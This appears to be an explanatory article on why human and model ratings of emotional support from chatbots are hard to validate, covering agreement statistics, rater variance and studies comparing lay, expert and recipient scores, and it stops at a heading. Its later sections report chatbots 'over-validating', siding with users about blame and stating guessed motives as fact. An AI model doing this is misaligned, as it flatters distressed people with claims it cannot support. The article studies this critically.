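# Why human ratings of emotional support from language models are hard to validate

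## Who rates emotional support, and what it takes to validate a rating

People increasingly write to chatbots when they are upset, and the language model behind the chatbot composes the replies. Researchers and developers often ask people to score these replies for empathy, helpfulness or support, then use the scores to compare models, approve them for use and train them. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that tune mental-health models on preferences between replies, or on reward signals that simulate a user's feedback. A flaw in the ratings can therefore affect how the model behaves.

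An invented case shows why the ratings are hard to check. A woman writes: "I missed Mum's birthday lunch because I'd been up three nights with the baby. My sister told everyone I'm selfish. I've been crying all afternoon and I never want to speak to her again." One model answers: "Three nights without sleep, and then to hear that from your sister. No wonder you're in tears. Does she know what your week has been like?" Another answers: "No wonder you're in tears. You were exhausted, and what she said was cruel. You don't owe her anything, least of all a phone call." Both replies comfort her, but the first goes on to ask whether her sister knows about her week, while the second takes her side against her sister.

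The woman is the recipient, the person in distress to whom the reply is addressed. She may well prefer the siding reply, because her family has just heard her called selfish and she wants someone to take her side. Even a gentle question could sound like an excuse for her sister. Anyone else who scores the replies is a third-party rater. Lay raters have no professional training and are usually paid for the task through a website. A lay rater might score the two replies equally, since both are warm and neither contains anything rude or false. Expert raters include clinicians and people trained in psychology or communication. A clinician might put the questioning reply first, because the model has only her side of the story and the siding reply reinforces a judgement she reached after three nights awake. These three raters can disagree without any of them being careless, and a fact missing from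 the message could overturn any of their rankings. If the sister has belittled her for years, for example, the question looks naive and the siding reply looks sound.

### Three targets for one score

The three people disagree largely because they are answering different questions. A rating may be meant to measure what the reply contains, how the recipient feels when she reads it, or whether she is better off later. Each of these needs its own criterion, an outside standard for checking the rating.

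The content of a reply is the easiest to establish. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions from four rating schemes. One of them, EPITOME, which draws on conversations from the forum site Reddit, asks whether the reply tries to explore the writer's experiences and feelings. The questioning reply does and the siding reply does not, and a rater can show this by pointing to the words. The natural criterion is a written definition, applied by people who have learned to use it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *What Users Cannot See*, working with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours. These included forms of endorsement (agreeing with the recipient's account of who or what is to blame, as distinct from acknowledging the feeling). Raters marked each behaviour as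 present or absent and, where present, graded its strength from 1 to 4. Two expert raters from a university counselling programme supplied the reference scores. Such a criterion can show that a rater has spotted endorsement, but not that endorsement was a bad idea in that case. Chi and colleagues accept that it may be the right response to someone whom others have treated unfairly.

Other questions in Kumar and colleagues' list look similar on a form but concern the recipient's feelings. The Perceived Empathy scheme has raters estimate how far reading the reply "would make the discloser feel understood", validated, accepted, cared for and seen. A third-party rater has to guess at these feelings. Psychologists use the term empathic accuracy for how closely such a guess matches what the other person reports, and the obvious criterion is the recipient's own report. That report is imperfect,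 since recipients can be polite or in a generous mood, but nobody else has better access to the feeling.

The choice between these two criteria can change which raters look competent. Kumar and colleagues used agreement among experts as their benchmark, and lay raters did poorly by that standard. But where recipients had scored the replies, lay raters came closer to the recipients' scores than experts did. Median agreement with recipients was 0.33 for lay raters and 0.11 for experts, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and lay raters may both score generously, which would make their scores more alike even if the lay raters had no insight. This warning applies to any study that uses self-report as the standard.

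A rater reads the reply before anyone can know whether the recipient will be better off later. In the invented case, being better off might mean that the woman has slept, made peace with her sister, or kept away from someone who harms her. The criterion is a later measurement of her wellbeing, compared with what it would have been after a different reply or none. In practice, this means following up two comparable groups. Few rating studies attempt this. Chi and colleagues state that they measured properties of replies and no psychological outcomes.

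Some questions fall outside all three targets. Raters using the Perceived Empathy scheme, for example, must also judge how much effort the responder put into writing, which they can't determine from a transcript. The single broad question "How supportive is this reply?" is more common. It is also more troublesome, because each rater privately picks a target and the researcher then averages answers to different questions.

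### Reliability without validity

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) defines reliability and validity in terms that also apply to ratings of emotional support. An instrument is reliable if it produces similar results under consistent conditions. Inter-rater reliability is the consistency of scores when different people rate the same items. An instrument is valid if its results agree with other measures of the same thing, which requires an external criterion. The paper adds that studies of image quality often have no reference standard and so concentrate on reliability. Research on emotional support is in much the same position.

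Agreement between raters can be mistaken for correctness. If two raters both habitually call the longer reply more supportive, they will agree almost perfectly, however many replies they rate, but their scores will measure length rather than support.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) gives a real example from a related task. Lin built 880 automated raters by combining 11 language models with different instructions and scoring rules. Each one rated 189 interviews for eight symptoms of depression, and Lin compared the ratings with a questionnaire the interviewees had filled in about themselves. Each rater's scores for the eight symptoms were generally very consistent with one another (a median of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1). But across raters, this consistency had a correlation of only 0.02 with how well they identified the people who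 reported depression. Lin's explanation is that a model can base all eight scores on one overall impression, whether that impression is right or wrong. The raters also shared mistakes. When Lin made each of the more accurate raters select the same number of people as depressed, two raters differed on 18% of participants, while a rater and the questionnaire differed on 24%.

Lin's study tested machines judging depression, so its figures don't directly measure how well people judge comfort, though the same logic applies. Raters whose scores held steady when Lin reworded the instructions tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.71, so reliability still has some value. Scores that change with the phrasing of the question are poor evidence about the person and good reason to distrust a rating, but stable scores are a much weaker reason to trust one, and how weak depends on what stayed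 stable.

Agreement can also mislead when it comes from the easy part of the task. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined how researchers report agreement when they evaluate AI systems, using four raters to code a body of literature. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (explained below), was 0.83 on which agreement statistic a paper had used and 0.54 on whether the paper had used it properly, the judgement on which the study's main finding depended. Raters of emotional support could similarly agree readily that a reply contains a question, but much less readily on whether the question helps.

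### Four ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that some agreement comes free. Two people tossing coins will match about half the time, as Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, point out. Cohen's kappa, written κ, removes that share:

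κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the proportion of items on which the two raters agree. Pe is the proportion on which they would be expected to agree if each kept the same overall rate of yes and no but answered independently of the other. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters, A and B, sort 100 replies as supportive or not.

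| | B: supportive | B: not supportive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supportive | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| A: not supportive | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on 75 replies, so Po is 0.75. A says yes to 85% of the replies and B to 80%. If they answered independently at those rates, both would say yes 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 of the time and both would say no 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 of the time, so Pe is 0.71. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.14, which means their agreement is about a seventh of the way from chance to perfect. The table also shows that of the 30 replies at least one rater rejected, both rejected only 5. The 75% figure is therefore close to useless if the ratings are meant to catch unsupportive replies.

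If the 25 disagreements stay the same but the remaining ratings are balanced, with 38 shared yeses and 37 shared noes, raw agreement is still 0.75 but kappa rises to about 0.50. Kowalska and colleagues show the same effect with two examiners who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 88% of the eyes, nearly all of them fit, but kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that fit and unfit were about equally common, with the same number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

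A low kappa may mean that the raters cannot tell good replies from bad, or that the sample holds too few bad replies to show whether they can. Ratings bunched at the top of a scale produce this ambiguity, and a reader cannot resolve it without the table of counts. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on yes and on no separately (here about 0.85 and 0.29). They also call the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "slight" or "good", somewhat arbitrary. Geijer and colleagues advise against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms.

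Simple kappa treats all disagreements between raters as equal. That suits a yes-or-no question, but on a five-point scale it ignores the difference between a minor disagreement, such as 4 against 5, and a serious one, such as 1 against 5. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more. In the common quadratic version, which Kumar and colleagues used, the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a four-point difference is penalised sixteen times as much as a one-point difference.

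Both versions of Cohen's kappa compare two raters at a time, but many rating studies use dozens of people who each see a few replies. Krippendorff's alpha suits these studies better. It measures how far the observed disagreement falls below the disagreement expected by chance. As *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* explains, it works with any number of raters and any type of scale, and it allows missing ratings as long as at least two people have scored each item.

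The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from differences between raters and from noise. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people rated 80 sentences for how positive or negative the emotion was, and the ICC was 0.95, so nearly all the variation came from differences between the sentences. Bunched scores lower this coefficient too. If every reply in a set is about equally good, small disagreements between raters make up most of the variance.

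An ICC depends heavily on whether a rater who always scores a point lower than the others counts as disagreeing, and on whether the figure describes a single rater or the average of several. Geijer and colleagues insist that researchers report both choices. If the ICC for a single rater is 0.30, the standard formula gives about 0.81 for the mean of ten such raters. Averaging reduces individual raters' random errors, but not an error that all ten share, such as the preference for longer replies.

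Any of these coefficients can be evidence of validity if one of the two sets of scores is the criterion itself. In Kumar and colleagues' data, for example, the weighted kappa of 0.33 compares lay raters' scores with those of recipients, which are the criterion. The same statistic calculated between two lay raters would measure only reliability, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose scores it compares.

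### How many people use chatbots for support

How much the validity of these ratings matters depends partly on how many people use chatbots for emotional support. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten did. The share ranged from 20% of those under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) estimated that in November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Brown University School of Public Health (2025) reported an earlier estimate of about one in eight for adolescents and young adults.

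Other surveys give higher figures, largely because they count differently. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI, and almost half of those with severe psychological distress, turn to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Gottfried and colleagues' one in ten is a share of all US adults, and it rests on a narrower description of support. About half of US adults use chatbots, so their figure is equivalent to roughly a fifth of users.

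In McBain and colleagues' survey, 91.7% of the young people who sought this advice called it somewhat or very helpful. Ratings bunched this closely, like those in the worked example, leave little room to tell a good reply from a poor one. In a Pew survey from June 2026, reported in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 39% of adults thought chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought they do more to help. The two results are compatible because the young users were judging advice they had received and the adults were predicting chatbots' effect on other people, but neither survey measured whether anyone was better off.

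## How far people differ in whom they find supportive

Averaging ratings from more people reduces random error, but not all disagreement is error. If people want different things from someone who comforts them, a larger panel gives a more precise average preference, which a particular recipient still may not share. Psychologists who study support between people can measure how much of the disagreement comes from these differences in preference.

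### The social relations model

The social relations model treats a rating as the sum of four terms. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2020), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model*, write it as:

y_ij = β + p_i + t_j + r_ij

Here y_ij is the rating that person i gives provider j, and β is the grand mean, the average of all the ratings. The perceiver effect, p_i, is how far above or below average person i tends to rate everybody. The provider effect, t_j, is how far above or below average everybody tends to rate provider j. The relationship effect, r_ij, is how far this rating departs from what those two effects predict.

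Suppose three students rate how supportive they find the same three tutors, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Hall | Price | Webb | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Omar | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Jean | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Ruth is a generous rater, with a perceiver effect of +1, and Hall is the most popular tutor, with a provider effect of +1. Omar's ratings average 6, the same as the grand mean, so the model predicts that he will give Hall a 7. He gives Hall a 5, his lowest rating for any tutor, which makes the relationship effect −2.

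Across many people and providers, the variance of the ratings is the sum of the variances of the three effects, and researchers report each as a share of the total. They can separate the three only if several people rate the same providers, as in a round-robin, where every member of a group rates every other member. Asking people about their own mothers and best friends doesn't separate them, because a high rating for a mother could mean that she is supportive to everyone or that she suits this one child. Shorey and Lakey (2011), in *Perceived and Capitalization Support Are Substantially Similar*, used this simpler design with 356 students. They attributed 17% of the variance in perceived support to the students' general tendencies and 60% to providers and relationships together, but could not divide the 60% further.

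### How ratings of people divide

In *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, Lakey (2016) reports a meta-analysis in which relationship effects made up 62% of the variance in perceived support, perceiver effects 27% and provider effects 7%. Lakey cites similar results from PhD students rating faculty members, young athletes rating their coaches, and marines, roommates and sorority sisters rating one another. In *Integrating Mentoring and Social Support Research*, Giblin and Lakey (2010) likewise found that medical trainees' ratings of their instructors' support depended strongly on the particular pairing of trainee and instructor.

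Only 7% of the variance in ratings of supportiveness reflects agreement that some providers are more supportive than others. At that level, two people's ratings of the same set of providers would correlate at about 0.10. The method can produce higher figures. When people rate one another's leadership after a group task, according to Lakey, 40% of the variance reflects the leader and 20% reflects the pairing of rater and leader. People who have worked together briefly can evidently agree to a fair extent on who leads well, but much less on who is supportive.

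All the studies above asked recipients how supportive they found someone. Alsayed Hasan, Jiwa and colleagues (2026), in *One-size-fits-all or friend-specific?*, measured how much support people visibly gave. They recruited 87 groups of four friends and had the friends in each group talk in pairs over video. For five minutes one friend described a source of stress, such as grades or family trouble, while the other responded, and then they swapped. Research assistants scored each conversation for several types of support. Relationship effects accounted for 34 to 62% of the variance, depending on the type, and the giver's general habits accounted for 13 to 22%. The recipient's tendency to draw out support accounted for about 10% of the variance in emotional support and in advice, and less for the other types.

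The provider's share here is two to three times the 7% in the meta-analysis. One reason may be that a friend can respond in much the same way to everybody, and observers record this as consistency, but recipients differ in how they take it. Lakey, Lutz and Scoboria (2004), in *The Information Used to Judge Supportiveness*, estimate that the support people receive and how supportive they judge the provider to be share only about 9% of their variance. So even accurate ratings of a reply's content may be a poor guide to how supportive the recipient finds it.

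The relationship share in the friendship study also includes the effect of the problem being discussed. Someone who gave one friend practical advice about exams and another friend sympathy about a parent may have been adapting more to the problems than to the friends. The share was smallest for unhelpful behaviour such as criticising or interrupting, which Alsayed Hasan and colleagues suggest depends more on the person who does it.

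Loncke, Eichelsheim and colleagues (2018), in *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components*, used data on perceived support from about 500 Dutch families. Mother, father, an adolescent and a sibling each rated the support they got from the other three. The results varied with who was rating whom, but perceiver effects were often well above the 27% in the meta-analysis. Because people rated only their own family, these effects may partly reflect contentment with family life rather than a general tendency to find people supportive. A further 7 to 19% of the variance reflected the general level of support in the family.

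| Study | Who scores what | Recipient | Provider | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakey's meta-analysis | Recipients rate people they know | 27% | 7% | 62% |
| Alsayed Hasan and colleagues | Research assistants score support given in one conversation | About 10% or less | 13–22% | 34–62% |
| Loncke and colleagues | Family members rate one another | 19–56% | 2–21% | Not separable from error |

### How many raters a panel needs

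Suppose the 62/27/7 split holds for some set of providers, and the same k people rate all of them. A harsh rater lowers every provider's average equally, so perceiver effects don't disturb the comparison. Relationship effects do, along with the 4% of variance that the three figures leave over. Together they come to 0.66, and averaging over k people divides this by k. The reliability of the average is then:

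0.07 / (0.07 + 0.66/k)

Reliability is 0.24 with 3 raters, 0.51 with 10, and 0.91 with 100. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies a formula of the same form to ratings of language models and treats 0.80 as adequate for individual-level decisions. Reaching 0.80 here would take 38 raters. The figures are a little worse if each provider has different raters, as often happens in online studies, because differences in raters' harshness no longer cancel out. The 0.66 becomes 0.93, and reliability falls to 0.18 with 3 raters and 0.88 with 100.

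A panel of 100 can therefore rank providers fairly reliably by their average rating, but that ranking only weakly predicts how any one person will rate them. Even the true averages, which would take a far larger panel to measure, would account for only 7% of the variance in individual ratings, a correlation of √0.07, or about 0.26. The correlation rises to about 0.31 when each person's ratings are compared only with one another, which removes differences in how harshly people rate. If the effects are normally distributed, a person comparing two providers would give the higher rating to the one with the higher true average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

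The provider with the highest average rating is still the best choice for someone who has to pick one for everybody. But the average is a poor basis for predicting whether a particular recipient will find that provider supportive, and an equally poor basis for dismissing a rater who disagrees with the panel, since most people disagree with it substantially.

### Taste or measurement error

The calculation for individuals is less secure than the one for panels because it depends on whether the 0.66 consists of settled differences in taste or of random error. A panel's reliability is the same either way. If half of the 62% were error, a provider's true average would correlate at about 0.43 with a person's settled opinion, which is weak but much higher than 0.31. So it matters how well the studies separated taste from error. Loncke and colleagues point out that the two can't be separated at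 all when each pair has only a single score.

Alsayed Hasan and colleagues used two scores for each type of support, an overall judgement and a combination of specific behaviours, and counted only what the two scores shared as relationship variance. Shorey and Lakey did something similar by splitting their questionnaire into odd and even questions. This deals with careless answers to single questions but not with moods, because a student who has quarrelled with her mother that morning may mark her down on every question. For this reason, two of Shorey and Lakey's three samples filled in the questionnaire twice, a week apart. Providers and relationships together made up 72% of the variance in the sample that answered once, and 62% and 49% in the samples that answered twice. Shorey and Lakey saw no important difference, and three groups of students are too few to be sure, but passing moods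 would produce a drop in this direction.

Studies with repeated meetings give stronger evidence that much of the relationship effect is real. Neely, in *Personality and social influences on the link between support and affect*, found that relationship effects were stable across occasions. In an experiment Lakey describes, people had brief conversations with strangers, and their reactions to the first conversation predicted which strangers they would find unusually supportive weeks and months later. Random error could not have produced that result. A good part of the 62% is therefore probably taste, although nobody has established how much.

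### From acquaintances to single replies

A more serious doubt is that figures from people who know each other may not apply to strangers reading a reply on a screen. Roommates can draw on their shared history when they judge how supportive someone is, while a person reading one reply has only a few sentences to judge. That gives readers less to react to differently, so they might agree more than roommates do.

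However, people's tastes differ even when they have never met the person they are judging. In two studies that Lakey describes, people read descriptions of more than 100 providers, each a short list of traits such as "somewhat reliable" and "not tender-hearted", and judged how supportive each would be. They differed in which traits they gave weight to. Lakey and colleagues had 80 students judge how supportive four characters from the sitcom *Friends* would be if the students actually knew them. Earlier experiments used five-minute videotapes of staged conversations. Summarizing the earlier research, including these experiments, Lakey and colleagues report that the pairing of judge and provider had the strongest influence, and they regard this influence as "personal taste" rather than error.

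The closest study for text from a language model is *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026). It used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Each online participant read five at random and rated how satisfied they would be to receive each one and how far its author seemed to show three kinds of empathy. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, differences between raters accounted for 27 to 32% of the variance in ratings, and differences between texts for 19 to 22%. In the second, with 500 participants, the ranges were 18 to 31% and 8 to 18%. The share for texts leaves out the average difference between human and GPT-4 texts, which the study estimated separately, so it somewhat understates how far readers agreed.

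The rater share is close to the 27% for people who know each other, but the text share in the first experiment is about three times the 7% for providers. This changes the panel calculation considerably for the satisfaction question. The average from three people who rated every text would have a reliability of about 0.52 instead of 0.24, and a text's true average would correlate with one reader's score at about 0.44 instead of 0.26. Strangers reading advice seem to agree more than friends and relatives judging one another, though still not closely.

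About half the variance in the first experiment remains unexplained. Each reader scored each text only once, with one question per quality, so this remainder mixes individual taste with error. The readers were also third parties imagining a situation, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that people in acute need of empathy might respond differently.

How much people agree also depends on which texts they rate. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that people applied different standards to the same text but still generally scored an empathetic reply above a neutral or unempathetic one. People will therefore agree more on a test set that includes some cold replies than on one in which every reply is warm.

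A study that matched the research on human support would need recipients as its raters. Each would write about a problem of their own and rate replies from the same set of models, which would take the place of the human providers. Since recipients would send different messages and read different replies, each would have to send several messages. Otherwise, one unusually good reply could be mistaken for a lasting fit between a recipient and a model. The messages should also vary, since *SENSE-7* (2025) found that both personal characteristics and the context of the conversation affect how empathic a chatbot seems.

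Recipients would also have to rate at least some replies more than once, to separate taste from error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which analyses the scores that language models give to AI systems, uses three runs per combination for the same reason. Repeating the ratings is harder with people in distress, because someone who has calmed down by the following week may reasonably find the same reply less comforting, and that change would be counted as error. It would be simpler to ask readers like those in Festor and colleagues' study to rate the same texts again after a week. That would show how much of the remaining half is taste, but only for people who were not in trouble themselves.

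## Lay raters, trained raters and recipients compared

The readers in Festor and colleagues' study were all lay raters. A developer who finds that their tastes differ too much could hire experts instead, hoping that training gives raters a common standard. Two studies test this by having lay and expert raters score the same replies. One also includes scores from recipients, which make the experts' agreement look less impressive.

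### Experts, lay raters and models on the same conversations

Kumar and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) took 50 conversations from each of four collections. In all 200, a person responds to someone with a personal problem, so the study tested raters on human replies rather than a chatbot's. Each collection has its own rating framework, and the four frameworks contain 21 questions in total.

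| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Lay raters per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Paid workers discuss a situation that fits an assigned emotion | 3 | 2 |
| EPITOME | A Reddit post and one reply | 3 | 1, with up to an hour's training |
| Perceived Empathy | A spoken account of a problem and one written reply | 9 | 2–4 |
| Lend an Ear | A four-minute chat with a language model that plays someone with a problem at work | 6 | 2–11 |

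Three experts, all co-authors of the study, answered every question about each conversation, giving 1,050 answers each. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. They had only a brief introduction to the frameworks, whereas communication researchers normally practise together until they agree well enough. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat their experts' agreement as a lower bound, although the shared background of two experts may have raised it.

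The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58, with a range from 0.11 to 0.84. They agreed best on behaviour they could see in the text, such as advice and questions. The median was 0.77 for how much practical advice a reply gave and 0.76 for whether it explored the writer's experiences and feelings. It was 0.43 for whether a responder used paraphrase to show understanding, and 0.29 for whether a reply communicated understanding at all. Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to guesswork about intentions and feelings, which a transcript doesn't contain. In the invented case from earlier, the questioning reply opens by repeating two facts from the woman's message: "Three nights without sleep, and then to hear that from your sister." One expert could take this as a sign that the responder understands why she is upset, and another as repetition that anyone could produce.

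Lay raters agreed with the experts much less, with a median of 0.33 across the 21 questions. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its results and coefficient table both give 0.33.) The exception was EPITOME's question about warmth and concern, where a single lay rater's agreement with the experts was 0.70, higher than the experts' agreement with one another.

Lay raters gave higher average scores than experts on 18 questions, and they read some remarks differently. In one Lend an Ear conversation, the responder wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. One lay rater agreed, but three others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations the experts found dismissive, at least one lay rater saw validation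 or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in this way. This comparison is slightly unfair to the lay raters, since some conversations had up to 11 of them and a larger group is more likely to include one odd reading.

Small panels may explain another part of the gap. Kumar and colleagues report that averaging lay scores did not bring them up to the experts' level, but the typical Lend an Ear conversation had three lay raters, and those in the other collections had at most four. The earlier panel calculations suggest that averages from so few people are still noisy, so this result is weak evidence of how an average from 30 lay raters would compare with the experts' scores.

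Language models' ratings came much closer to the experts' than lay raters' did. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded, and used Gemini for the main comparison. Its median agreement with the experts was 0.60, about the same as the experts' agreement with one another. Some of this advantage may come from the models' instructions, which included detailed guidance on empathic communication and three example conversations with experts' scores. A fairer comparison would give lay raters the same material.

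These model judges (language models that rate replies in place of a human) also had a serious weakness in judging whether a responder dismissed the other person's emotions. Gemini's agreement with the experts was only 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts on the same conversations. Matthew Groh, a co-author, remarks in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that model judges are "only as reliable as the framework is". But a workable framework isn't enough, since the experts could use this one moderately well and the model could not. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to test a model judge on this question before trusting it to find cold replies.

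Lay raters do better on narrower questions. Wu, Balloccu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Experts Needed?*, asked nine lay people and nine experts in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, to judge "reflections", in which a therapist briefly restates what a client has said. Everyone read a tutorial with examples, then judged only whether each reflection made sense in the conversation. The two groups' judgements correlated moderately to strongly. Lay raters agreed among themselves about as well as experts did when the reflections came from GPT-2, a weak early model (kappa of 0.42 and 0.44).

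The experts' kappa fell to 0.04 with the stronger GPT-3, although they agreed about as often as before. They marked 82% of its reflections as coherent, up from 38% for the weaker model, and kappa can fall when most items get the same label. A version of kappa that ignores these proportions barely changed (0.45 to 0.42). Raters of today's models face the same difficulty, because nearly every reply is fluent and relevant. Coherence is also a low standard, since a coherent reply can still be a bad idea.

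Lay people also tend to agree with a model judge when its scores for two conversations are far apart. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 150 lay people picked the more empathic of two conversations. They chose the one the model had scored higher 93% of the time when the scores differed by 10 points, but only 51% of the time when they differed by one point.

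### Scores from the recipients

All these comparisons use the experts as the standard, but that is the wrong standard for six of the questions in the Perceived Empathy framework, because they are about how the reply would make the recipient feel. The collection includes reports from the recipients themselves, who had recorded an account of a complicated situation in their own lives, received a reply and rated how it made them feel.

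The figures below are median weighted kappas for the six questions. The first three rows come from the coefficients that Kumar and colleagues list for each question, and the last two are the medians given earlier.

| Whose scores | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| One expert and another | About 0.6 |
| Experts and the model judge | 0.60 |
| Experts and lay raters | 0.18 |
| Lay raters and recipients | 0.33 |
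| Experts and recipients | 0.11 |

The experts agreed fairly well with one another about how recipients would feel, but hardly at all with the recipients. The first row alone therefore makes the experts' judgment of these feelings look more dependable than it was. Lay raters also agreed with experts less on these six questions than on the other 15, where median agreement was 0.34. So part of the poor agreement that counted against lay raters comes from questions on which the experts were a poor standard.

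Kumar and colleagues did not compare the models' ratings with those of recipients. Because Gemini agreed so closely with the experts on these questions, there is little reason to assume that it matched the recipients' ratings any better than the experts did.

The lay raters' lead over the experts is harder to interpret, because weighted kappa counts two kinds of disagreement at once. Raters lose marks if they put the replies in a different order from the recipients, and also if they use a different part of the scale. Suppose six recipients each score the reply they received, on a scale from 1 to 7, and an expert and a lay rater score the same six replies:

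| | Reply A | B | C | D | E | F | Weighted kappa with recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | |
| Expert | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Lay rater | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0.50 |

The expert ranks the replies exactly as the recipients do but scores each one three points lower. The lay rater's ranking only partly matches the recipients' (a correlation of 0.5), but the lay rater scores as generously as they do and so has a far higher kappa.

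This effect could occur in the real data, because recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 and lay raters usually scored higher than experts. The shared generosity that Kumar and colleagues warn about therefore probably explains some of the difference between 0.33 and 0.11. A correlation would show how much, because it ignores the overall level of the scores, but they report kappa for this comparison.

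Whether a rater's generosity should count depends on what the ratings are for. A developer choosing between two models only needs to rank them correctly, and a uniformly harsh expert wouldn't change the ranking. But if the developer wants to know whether most users feel heard, the scores must also be at the right level, and the expert in the example would be badly wrong.

In the experiment behind the recipients' scores, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak told recipients that a reply came from an AI or from a human, regardless of which had written it (University of Southern California [USC] news release, 2024). Recipients felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply, and this effect was about as large as the advantage of AI-written replies over human ones. Raters can't infer the label's effect from the text of the reply. The effect would therefore lower the agreement with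 recipients that any third-party rater, lay or expert, could reach, although it doesn't explain why experts did worse than lay raters.

The six questions also provide less evidence than six independent questions would. For eight of the nine questions in this framework, the experts' answers to the other questions predicted at least 90% of the variation in their answers. In effect, the experts recorded one overall impression several times for each of about 50 replies. This evidence is enough to show that agreement among experts doesn't establish how recipients feel, but not enough to show that lay raters judge those feelings better.

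### Comforting a person and taking their side

Developers may need to know more about a reply than how it made the recipient feel. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, Groh warns of "over-validation", in which a model assures people that they did everything right or treats their feelings as facts. A recipient may well enjoy such a reply and rate it highly. In a paper dated September 2026, Chi and colleagues measured this kind of behaviour separately from comfort.

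The researchers took 2,991 posts from Reddit communities where people vent or ask for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer each post three times. It answered once without any special instruction and once with an instruction that began "You are a close friend to the person who wrote the following message". The third instruction replaced "close friend" with "licensed therapist" and "person" with "client". Two model judges from other companies, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored the replies for the nine behaviours in the rating scheme. Both judges produced usable scores for 8,930 replies.

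A factor analysis, which groups behaviours that tend to occur together, sorted the nine into three sets. The examples here are invented replies to the woman who missed her mother's birthday lunch.

| Set | Behaviours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Treating feelings as understandable, calming the person, affirming their worth | "No wonder you're in tears." |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining some psychology, disputing the person's view of who is to blame | "Could she have been upset on your mum's behalf?" |
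| Endorse | Agreeing about who is to blame, stating guesses about motives as fact, raising the emotional temperature | "She said it to humiliate you." |

Endorse is slightly broader than endorsement as defined earlier, because it also includes language that intensifies emotion. Its correlation with Soothe was only 0.04, so a rater who knows that a reply is comforting can infer almost nothing about whether it takes sides. A score for warmth therefore can't be used as a score for endorsement.

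The friend and therapist instructions both made GPT-5.6 more soothing but moved the other two sets in opposite directions. The table shows the change from the uninstructed replies in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the scores normally vary.

| Instruction | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

These shifts are modest. Friend replies were 13 percentage points more likely than therapist replies to state a guess about motives or outcomes as fact, and 7 points more likely to agree with the writer about blame. They were not reliably more heated, which may make it easier to overlook that they took the writer's side more often. The gap was wider for people who were venting than for people who had asked for advice.

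### What lay majorities caught and missed

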